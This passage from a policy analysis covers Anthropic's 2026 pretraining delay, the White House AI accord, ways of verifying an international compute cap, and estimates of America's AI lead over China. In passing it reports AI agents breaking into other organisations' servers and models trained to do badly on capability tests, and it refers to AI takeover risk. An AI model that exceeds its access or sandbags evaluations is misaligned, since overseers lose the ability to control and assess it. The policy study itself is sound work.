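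Lifland calls the figures for the longer rule highly uncertain, and nobody has yet observed the whole process they describe. If AI speeds up its own development less sharply than those figures assume, these rules would matter less, but there would also be less need for them. Lifland values the 14-day rule partly as practice, since a company that has followed a short waiting period will know more about how to run a long one.

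### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI responded to the November essay within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, which developers would raise as safety methods improved. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the risks of that level. OpenAI would track capability partly through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, though its chief scientist concedes that labs calculate it differently, according to UA.News. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. But the statement contained no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement, and it did not match Anthropic's delay.

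Releases continued throughout the autumn. 9to5Mac dates xAI's Grok 4.6 to 12 August, and 9to5Google dates Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 30 September. The calendar shows them alongside the pauses and the main releases from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Date (2026) | Held back | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | – | xAI: Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week training pause | – |
| 3 September | – | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, at first to selected customers |
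| 22 September | – | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses more training after the chatbot incident | – |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | – |
| 30 September | – | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| October | – | Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November | – | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its pretraining delay | – |

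Amodei published his first call for pacing on 12 September, and Anthropic released at least four models in the next two months. The release dates don't show whether anyone slowed down, because a model that came out in October reflects training decisions made months earlier. If Google or xAI had put off a large training run in November, outsiders might not notice until well into 2027.

According to ETV Bharat (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

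Earlier experience suggests that companies copy rivals' measures when doing so requires little sacrifice. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. Copying a delay requires a greater sacrifice, and companies have less reason to do it because they gain by carrying on while a rival slows down.

### The White House accord

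The only joint commitment of the year was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls work, an outside auditor would check them independently, and a board committee would oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

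In December it acquired dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

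None of these commitments requires anyone to train more slowly. But they show that six competitors will accept the same obligations on the same timetable when a government asks them to, at least when the obligations are light. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and could discuss pace there.

Anthropic's lobbying casts some doubt on the idea that it is only waiting for rules that bind everyone. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state law. Six weeks later,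 Amodei called for federal law to set minimum standards that states could add to, and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. The company may have changed its mind, or it may ask for stricter rules in public than in private.

### Who could check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay took place. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Outsiders can't verify the 14 days either. Anthropic draws the line between capabilities research and exempt safety work, and although Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge that line, it commits nobody to checking the 14 days or publishing a log. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and argues for a law on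 that basis.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the pause might be an ordinary gap in the schedule, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to spend its computing power on their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably produce a whistleblower.

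There is better evidence of a real delay in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches reports that it already mentioned a decision to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Misleading investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble, so even the hostile Tech Trenches writer believes that some delay occurred. Anthropic also told investors in the filing that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. The filing doesn't show whether the original date was ever firm, or how much compute the company redirected to other work.

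Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors don't mind a slowdown. The delay had been in the prospectus for a month, and Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining a major index that day, which forces index funds to buy.

The accord's external auditors will check whether a company's controls work. As Mascellino describes the accord, their job does not include checking whether a training run started when the company said it would.

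### Short slowdowns and long ones

The prediction that no company would slow down alone was wrong, at least if it covers slowdowns of a few weeks. A weaker version of the feasibility explanation could still be right, in which doubt that rivals will slow down too limits how far a company will go without them. Amodei's two waiting periods fit that version, and so does the difference in Anthropic's policy between what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for everyone.

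RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the StanislavKrym post, reasons like the official in Carlsmith's example who expects the rival to rush. If a company sees an 80% chance of things going well when it builds advanced AI quickly and 60% when another company does, stopping alone gives up the better odds. Slowing down while staying in front gives up much less, and might raise the 80%. On this reasoning, the ideal speed is as slow as possible without falling behind, which describes Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fairly well. A company that only wanted to stay ahead and look responsible would act the same way, so Anthropic's conduct so far doesn't show which motive it has.

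A long slowdown would separate them, and no company has tried one. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if its security and alignment work falls short in January. Another six weeks would bring the delay to about three months, which is roughly how far apart he thinks the leading American companies are.

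## Whether a slowdown could be verified: technical studies

A pact between companies or countries would need better verification than outsiders had for Anthropic's six-week delay. In the break-even calculation, verification mainly affects *h*, the chance that a signed pact holds.

### How much a check has to catch

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) discusses what AI researchers can learn from arms control. It describes the core task of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Inspectors don't have to catch every missing gram, because a few grams can't make a bomb, but they must detect a significant diversion before a bomb is built.

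An AI pact needs its own versions of "significant" and "timely". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at half their peak speed, would take about two years to reach that amount. Larger hidden sites would get there sooner in proportion:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | How hard the site is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
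|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Hard to hide |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the cap in under two weeks, probably before anyone found it. But the cap is below the compute used to train models that were already near the frontier in August 2025, so one breach of that size would gain the cheater little. A run a hundred times larger would take the same site three years, giving inspectors that long to find it. A site of around 10,000 chips is the dangerous case, because inspectors would have only about four months. These times assume 2025 algorithms and would shrink as algorithms improve.

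Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set a similar threshold in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They try to verify only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months.

Panda and McKeon say that people writing about AI confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control treaties let one state check another's weapons. The distinction matters for AI because a government can use courts and police to check its own companies but not a rival's. Even if Washington could confirm that OpenAI was complying with a slowdown, Beijing would still know little about whether Washington was.

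*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues from the history of nuclear testing that how much doubt to tolerate about compliance is a political judgment. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban differed mainly in how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests, and Scher and colleagues attribute this exemption to the difficulty of detecting them. Negotiators who can't agree on checks can therefore still agree on a narrower ban.

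### Deciding what counts

Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although their first stages were identical. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). A model's weights and code give off no such signal about how the model will behave.

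Hardware is easier, but the definitions are still awkward. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they limit the total computing capacity of a cluster. They treat separate chips as one cluster if the chips are in the same place, have fast enough links between them, or work together on a job. They also have to decide how to count lower-precision operations, which run faster, and whether further training of an old model counts as training.

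The hardest term to verify is superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to look for such development.

### What a pact could limit

A pact could limit things other than training compute, and inspectors would have to check something different for each. Several of these alternatives come from the AI Futures Project's proposals for regulating American companies, which it also considers promising for an international deal.

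| What the pact limits | Example | What inspectors would examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No run above 10^24 FLOP | Chips, power use, records of jobs | Better algorithms need less compute |
| Compute for AI research | At least 70% of compute serves outside customers | How a company divides its chips among jobs | Outside use can feed back into training |
| Capability | No model above a set test score | Tests of internal models | Tests lag behind models |
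| Waiting period | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Logs of which model did what | Deciding what counts as AI research |
| Risk | At most a 1% chance of catastrophe per month | The whole company | Assessors must guess |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability than compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Inspectors can estimate in advance how much compute a training run will use.

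The compute-share rule would let companies keep earning money from their existing models. The AI Futures Project suggests allocating 70% of compute to serving customers, 25% to safety research, and 5% to improving capabilities. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell it back to the company, so companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' logs. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, so a company that used the safety allowance to improve its models would give its competitors those improvements.

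Capability limits depend on testing, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements says AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A company might also submit a weaker model than its best, or train a model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

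To verify a waiting period, inspectors have to decide whether a piece of work is AI research. Writing code for a training run clearly is, but fixing a general tool that the training team also uses is harder to classify. If safety work is exempt, as in Anthropic's 14-day rule, inspectors also have to decide what counts as safety work.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer a trigger to a standing limit. Governments would define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and past that point companies would have an incentive to move resources to safer work. Inspectors would therefore have to measure how much of a lab's research is done by AI systems.

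A complete stop would be easier to check than any of these. If companies could use their compute only to serve customers, all frontier training would end, and auditors wouldn't have to judge the purpose of each experiment. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and proposes pacing instead, but pacing is harder to verify because inspectors have to follow what a working research lab is doing. His objection therefore has to be about whether governments would agree to a pause or whether one would be desirable.

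### From chip factories to spies

Checks would start with the chip supply chain, which depends on unusually few companies. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, another essential part. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes requiring the leading producers to hand over their production and sales records, then comparing the totals with the chips at declared sites.

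China's growing domestic chip industry is the main gap in this plan. Other governments would have little reason to trust a Chinese manufacturer's records unless their own inspectors were in the factory. Records also don't show where a chip is now, and many chips already sold have probably changed hands.

Investigators can look for the missing chips by their electricity use and physical footprint. Scher and colleagues expect governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks. To find smaller sites, governments would use sales records, interviews with people who build data centres, and police work. All of this depends on the host government being honest, so each side would also use satellites and its own intelligence agencies.

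Once inspectors know where a lab is, they can examine it directly. An AI Frontiers article describes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would get physical access to frontier companies and their data centres, and read-only access to internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records, and inspectors could use AI systems to search them. The article claims that such inspections require no new technology and could check compliance with even narrow rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing research by themselves.

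The drawback is that each country's inspectors would see the other's trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that labs leak anyway, since employees change jobs and states can steal what they want. This is plausible for research ideas, which people carry in their heads, but companies can do more to protect model weights. The argument is unlikely to reassure a company that, like Anthropic, has delayed a model partly to tighten its security.

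Embedded evaluators, the outsiders Anthropic has agreed to let work inside the company, are a milder version of the same idea. The AI Futures Project wants auditors with the access of "privileged internal employees" to enforce most of its proposals. They would confirm that compute listed as serving customers is used for that, that the company isn't training on customers' data, and that it has published the required safety work. They could also judge whether an AI system's activity counts as AI research. Such evaluators could reassure American companies about each other, but a Chinese official would have little reason to believe an American nonprofit's report about an American company, and would want Chinese evaluators there too.

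Checks built into chips could replace much of this human access. For example, chips could keep a secure record of what they run and let a monitor confirm it without seeing the data. Baker and colleagues note that some of the underlying security features are already common. MIRI warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop well-resourced states from tampering with the monitoring.

Equipment attached to the chips is a compromise, since some versions would work with existing hardware. Devices on the network could compare the data passing between chips with the jobs a company has declared. Power meters could estimate a site's total computing, and inspectors could rerun samples of declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the declared jobs were genuine and accounted for all the computing the meters recorded, none would be left for a secret run. A cruder measure is to connect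 the chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, that lets them run finished models but not train large ones.

Privacy-preserving computation could reduce what inspectors see. In this method, as Lawfare describes it, one party runs agreed code on its private data and proves to the other that the result is valid, without showing the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) sets out a scheme that would combine purpose-built hardware in data centres with a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run such computations.

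People are the remaining source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a cheater has and how loyal they are. If each of 500 people on a secret project has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. That chance rises to 61% if the project has only 50 people, or if it has 500 chosen for loyalty who each have a 0.1% chance of talking. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a large commercial lab than a small, carefully chosen state team.

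These checks differ a lot in how soon they could be ready:

| Check | Ready now? | Published estimate of time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Records exist, but international tracking doesn't | – |
| Finding large data centres | Yes, probably down to about 10,000 H100s | Days or weeks |
| Human inspectors in labs | Yes, with consent | – |
| Network devices, power meters and reruns | No, several technical problems remain | – |
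| Checks built into chips, secure against a state that fears exposure | No | 2–5 years of development |
| Weaker checks built into chips | Not yet | Months |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes, but with uncertain results | – |

The two estimates for checks built into chips come from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress by late 2025, so they thought the full two to five years remained. Manufacturers would then have to get the checks into use. Aarne and colleagues thought producing enough new chips might take four years, while Scher and colleagues hope that upgrading existing chips would take one or two if governments were already tracking them. The faster route would take three to seven years in total, ending between late 2028 and late 2032 if work had begun in late 2025.

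Much of the disagreement about whether anyone could verify a slowdown today comes from people having different kinds of check in mind. Jeremie Harris said that no technology exists to confirm that China has stopped, which is true if the check has to work remotely or protect each side's secrets. AI Frontiers is also right that inspectors could learn a great deal about known labs now if both governments let them in. Whether the governments would do so is a political question. A builder who says a pact is unverifiable should say which kind of check they mean.

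Fist and colleagues are unsure whether pacing is worth its downsides, but they still recommend developing verification technology now, because their approach to pacing would be impossible without preparation. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, also wants the US to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### The MIRI draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already offered a draft that drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The draft by Scher and colleagues explains in more detail how the checks would work.

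An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would oversee a technical body that runs the inspections. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Both countries would also keep verifying independently, so neither would have to rely on the joint inspectors.

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a company would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could order a halt if the model showed worrying abilities. The company could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

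The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. Nobody can take those weights back, so the ban is meant to stop people from substantially improving the models.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if necessary and register it. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track the chips, and the council could limit yearly production so that no country could stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving the agreement. If a site's chips couldn't be checked well enough, its operator would have to switch them off. This is the draft's most useful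 fallback, because confirming that a chip is off is much easier than working out what it is doing.

The research ban also covers work that would make the checks easier to defeat. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to banned research, so interviewing them is more practical. The approved list of training methods would also help, because an inspector who found an unfamiliar technique in a declared run would have evidence that someone had done banned research.

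Members would enforce the pact first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project that continued. They would also deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the pact. Concentrating chips in known places makes them easier to disable, which should discourage countries from openly breaking away.

Baker and colleagues ask more generally whether states could verify rules about AI models, data and code without exposing secrets. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six layers of verification: checks built into chips, devices on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. If they were fully independent and each missed half of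 all violations, the six together would miss fewer than 2%. The three that rely on people, which are the ones available now, would miss 12.5%. Those three would probably miss more in practice, since they all fail if a small, loyal group keeps quiet.

Both Scher and colleagues and Baker and colleagues distrust today's chips, so their papers disagree less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on research. Scher and colleagues believe their scheme would work if governments adopted it today, because it puts inspectors on site and switches off what they can't check. That approach sacrifices much more secrecy and use of the chips.

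The more serious difference is that Baker and colleagues' conclusions apply to thousands of chips running for months. Those conclusions don't cover the 16-chip limit or the research ban, which are the hardest parts of the MIRI draft to check. Their work supports the claim that governments could eventually verify a limit on very large training runs, but it is little evidence that they could verify the rest of the treaty.

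### Why a fixed cap loses force

The draft needs those harder parts because algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the cap would after two years do what takes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much compute today. Faster rates make the problem much worse:

| Yearly improvement | After two years, a 10^24 FLOP run matches a run today of | Time until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does today |
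|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 (9 times the cap) | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 (36 times) | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 (256 times) | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 (3,600 times) | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The 16- and 60-fold rates are estimates of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a leading lab's existing results falls. Followers can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its model's outputs. Under a pause the best models would stop improving, so followers would eventually run out of better models to learn from, and their progress would presumably slow. High catch-up rates therefore suggest that many more people could soon rebuild the best models that existed when the pact began, but they are weaker evidence that a small run could produce something far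 beyond those models.

Progress can also come in jumps, and inspectors might have no warning of the next one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

One response to algorithmic progress is to keep lowering the cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP within two years, and the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to fewer than two. At six times a year, the cluster limit would be less than half of one H100, which begins to cover ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an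 emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the council's approval, and a country that was ahead in algorithms would have a reason to veto it.

The other reply is to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. For a compute cap to weaken by no more than a factor of ten in a decade, algorithms would have to improve by less than about 1.26 times a year. If they improved by three times a year, the cap would weaken by a factor of 59,000 over the decade. Over two years, that rate would weaken it by a factor of nine, which a slowdown could tolerate if the cap started well below the dangerous level, so it might not need a research ban. A pause lasting decades would need one. So someone who thinks safety needs two years can support a pact that relies mostly on counting chips, while someone who thinks it needs decades is also asking governments to police what scientists work on.

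Governments could also do some of that policing by monitoring chips, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether each is capabilities research. Small experiments and work on paper would escape this, so governments would still depend on interviews, informants and surveillance of researchers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

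Secrecy is a particular problem here because inspectors need to see methods as well as chips. Daley notes that more assurance exposes more secrets. Inspectors who read a rival's training code to confirm that it contains nothing new will learn whatever it does contain, and may take home improvements that gradually weaken the cap.

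## What a pause by one country or company would cost: estimates of the lead over China and rival labs

A company or country that pauses alone doesn't stop its rivals. The usual objection is that it only changes who builds the most powerful AI and loses the influence that comes with being ahead. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) applies this objection to countries. It argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for using it, and that the Chinese government would use it for repression and military advantage. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also expects talks with China about safety to go best when the US has a large lead.

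Someone who accepts all this will think a failed pause is much worse than no attempt, and so will set F high in the break-even formula. The size of F depends on how much of the lead the pause uses up and how much less careful the next builder is.

Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. In 2025 only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs published any safety evaluation results. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures concern misuse and don't show that a Chinese lab would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence. The agents that broke into other organisations' servers in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic.

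### When one company stops

In Amodei's "Race to the Top", a leading company influences others partly through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

A company that stopped training could go on selling its existing models, but competitors would soon offer better ones and some customers would leave. It would also attract fewer researchers, and some of its own might leave. Qian explains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese labs struggle to recruit from the US because they are short of chips, they pay about an eighth as much, and their staff don't see progress at the frontier. An American lab that paused would still have its chips and money, at least at first, but it would no longer be at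 the frontier.

The leading American labs are only months apart, so a company that pauses can quickly lose its lead. A company that is three months ahead and halts for six ends up three months behind, unless its rivals slow down too.

Defenders of a lone pause argue that a company can use its lead to do safety work, which is roughly what Anthropic is trying with its delay. They also argue that a company that keeps going can lose time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, a company might lose little or no speed overall. Whether it would avoid them is very uncertain, since a slower lab can have accidents too.

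A pause could also signal that a company takes the danger seriously. Amodei says rivals copy practices that win recruits, and a pause that sets a company back might win some. But Anthropic's delay has not yet led OpenAI, the competitor that matters most to it, to match it.

Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a pause by the leading company should also slow its rivals somewhat. That includes Chinese firms that copy American models. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. How much one lab's absence would slow everyone else is unknown, but it is probably not much, because at least two other American labs are close behind.

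Companies could agree among themselves to keep their risk below a common level. The AI Futures Project calls such an agreement fragile, because any frontier company could defect and restart the race. A law binding every American lab would remove most of the problem, since none could win customers by continuing while the others stopped, but it would not bind Chinese labs.

### How far behind Chinese models are

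David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him and disputes that conclusion, but his estimate is close to most measurements.

The most cited estimate of the US lead over China comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when American and Chinese models reached similar scores. The Chinese models arrived seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

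Epoch's scores are imprecise. DeepSeek released V3.2 ten days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the two models were 7.4 points apart. The uncertainty range for V3.2 alone was 6.2 points wide, so an average over many models is more reliable than any one comparison.

Other groups measure the gap differently. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, with results on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on the length of tasks a model can complete, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes the results. The UK's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed frontier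 models, according to NDTV.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Release dates of US and Chinese models with similar index scores | 7 months on average |
| Tveit Ihle | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Tveit Ihle | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task, open-weight against closed models | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight Chinese models against closed models | 4–7 months |

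The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that the lower estimates of the lead are too low. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to, and a US government study in May found a gap similar to the one he found on private benchmarks.

Changes in the lead are even harder to estimate than its size. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But Mozilla's data stopped on 1 September, and in November the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that chip restrictions and new defences against copying might widen the gap to nine months.

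Measurements based on public releases also miss models that companies have built but not released. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Its December 2026 analysis therefore adds two months to the lead, bringing it to about nine months. The two-month adjustment is the author's personal estimate.

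### What compute and copying contribute

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated the lead from compute instead of test scores. By its count, ChinaTalk reports, the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the US about 13 months ahead.

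Chinese labs are only about half that far behind, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation. It estimates that copying from American models in this way recovers about 6.5 months, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. These figures are consistent, because if a 16-fold advantage (four doublings) equals 13 months, each doubling equals about 3.25 months and a fourfold gain (two doublings) equals 6.5 months.

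Other compute ratios give somewhat different leads. Parrack puts the advantage of the US as a whole at 9 to 1, which would mean a lead of about ten months at the same rate. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, while IFP's rate gives just under 11 months. The ratio also depends on whether one counts the computing power each country produces or uses. 80,000 Hours says the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but Chinese companies use a lot of American chips.

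The estimate for distillation is less certain than the one for compute, because IFP had to rely on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments. In one of them, a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. This shows that distillation works well on small models, but a frontier model needs far more data. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, in Washington, reached a similar overall estimate, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

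ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", which describes how cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese labs also wait for training data and practice environments to become cheaper, read about techniques that American labs have shown to work, and may steal secrets. Its author therefore thinks following the US is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

### Whether China would slow down too

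If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing the US should slow China. MTS Live's *America First* suggested this in August but presented it as speculation. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the useful quantity is the gap that would exist if the US slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US.

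ChinaTalk's analysis considers two ways of slowing down. One is input limits, where the government restricts what companies put into research, for example by capping compute or the use of AI to automate research. This slows the frontier itself. ChinaTalk concludes that it would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, for two reasons. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. China is also short of chips.

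Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the American lab cut its research compute to 29% of the present level, the two would have equal compute and move at about the same speed, so the lead would stay roughly where it was. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a slightly stricter limit, capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. In their example, a company now uses 64%, so it would keep 23% of its present research compute. That would be about 0.8 times what the Chinese lab has, if the Chinese lab also spends 64% on such research, and the American lead would shrink slowly.

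Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Under release delays, companies keep building models but test them for longer before releasing them. If following the US saves Chinese labs six months, and American labs hold their models for an extra six months, the Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap between American and Chinese labs would probably hold and might widen. But capabilities would keep growing inside American companies, which could keep using unreleased models to build better ones. So release delays protect the lead better than input limits do, but they give researchers much less time to solve alignment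 before more dangerous models exist.

A complete halt is simpler to work through. Suppose the US is seven months ahead and stops improving its models for six months. If Chinese labs keep their usual speed, the lead falls to one month. If their speed halves because they have nothing new to copy, they gain only three months and the lead falls to four. The halving is an assumption, and the answer changes a lot with it:

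| Chinese speed during a US halt | Lead left after 6 months | Lead left after 12 months | Halt that uses up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 month | None; China is 5 months ahead | 7 months |
| Half | 4 months | 1 month | 14 months |
| A third | 5 months | 3 months | 21 months |

IFP's figures give some idea of how fast Chinese labs would progress during an American halt. With compute alone, they would need about 13 months to match today's American models. With copying, they usually need about half that. During a halt they would have no newer models to learn from, but American companies would presumably still sell their current ones, and Chinese labs could keep copying those. Catching up would therefore take between 6.5 and 13 months, which puts their speed between half the usual rate and the usual rate. In a short halt it might be close to usual, because they would still have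 months of existing American work to absorb, so the argument that China slows when the US slows is weakest for short pauses.

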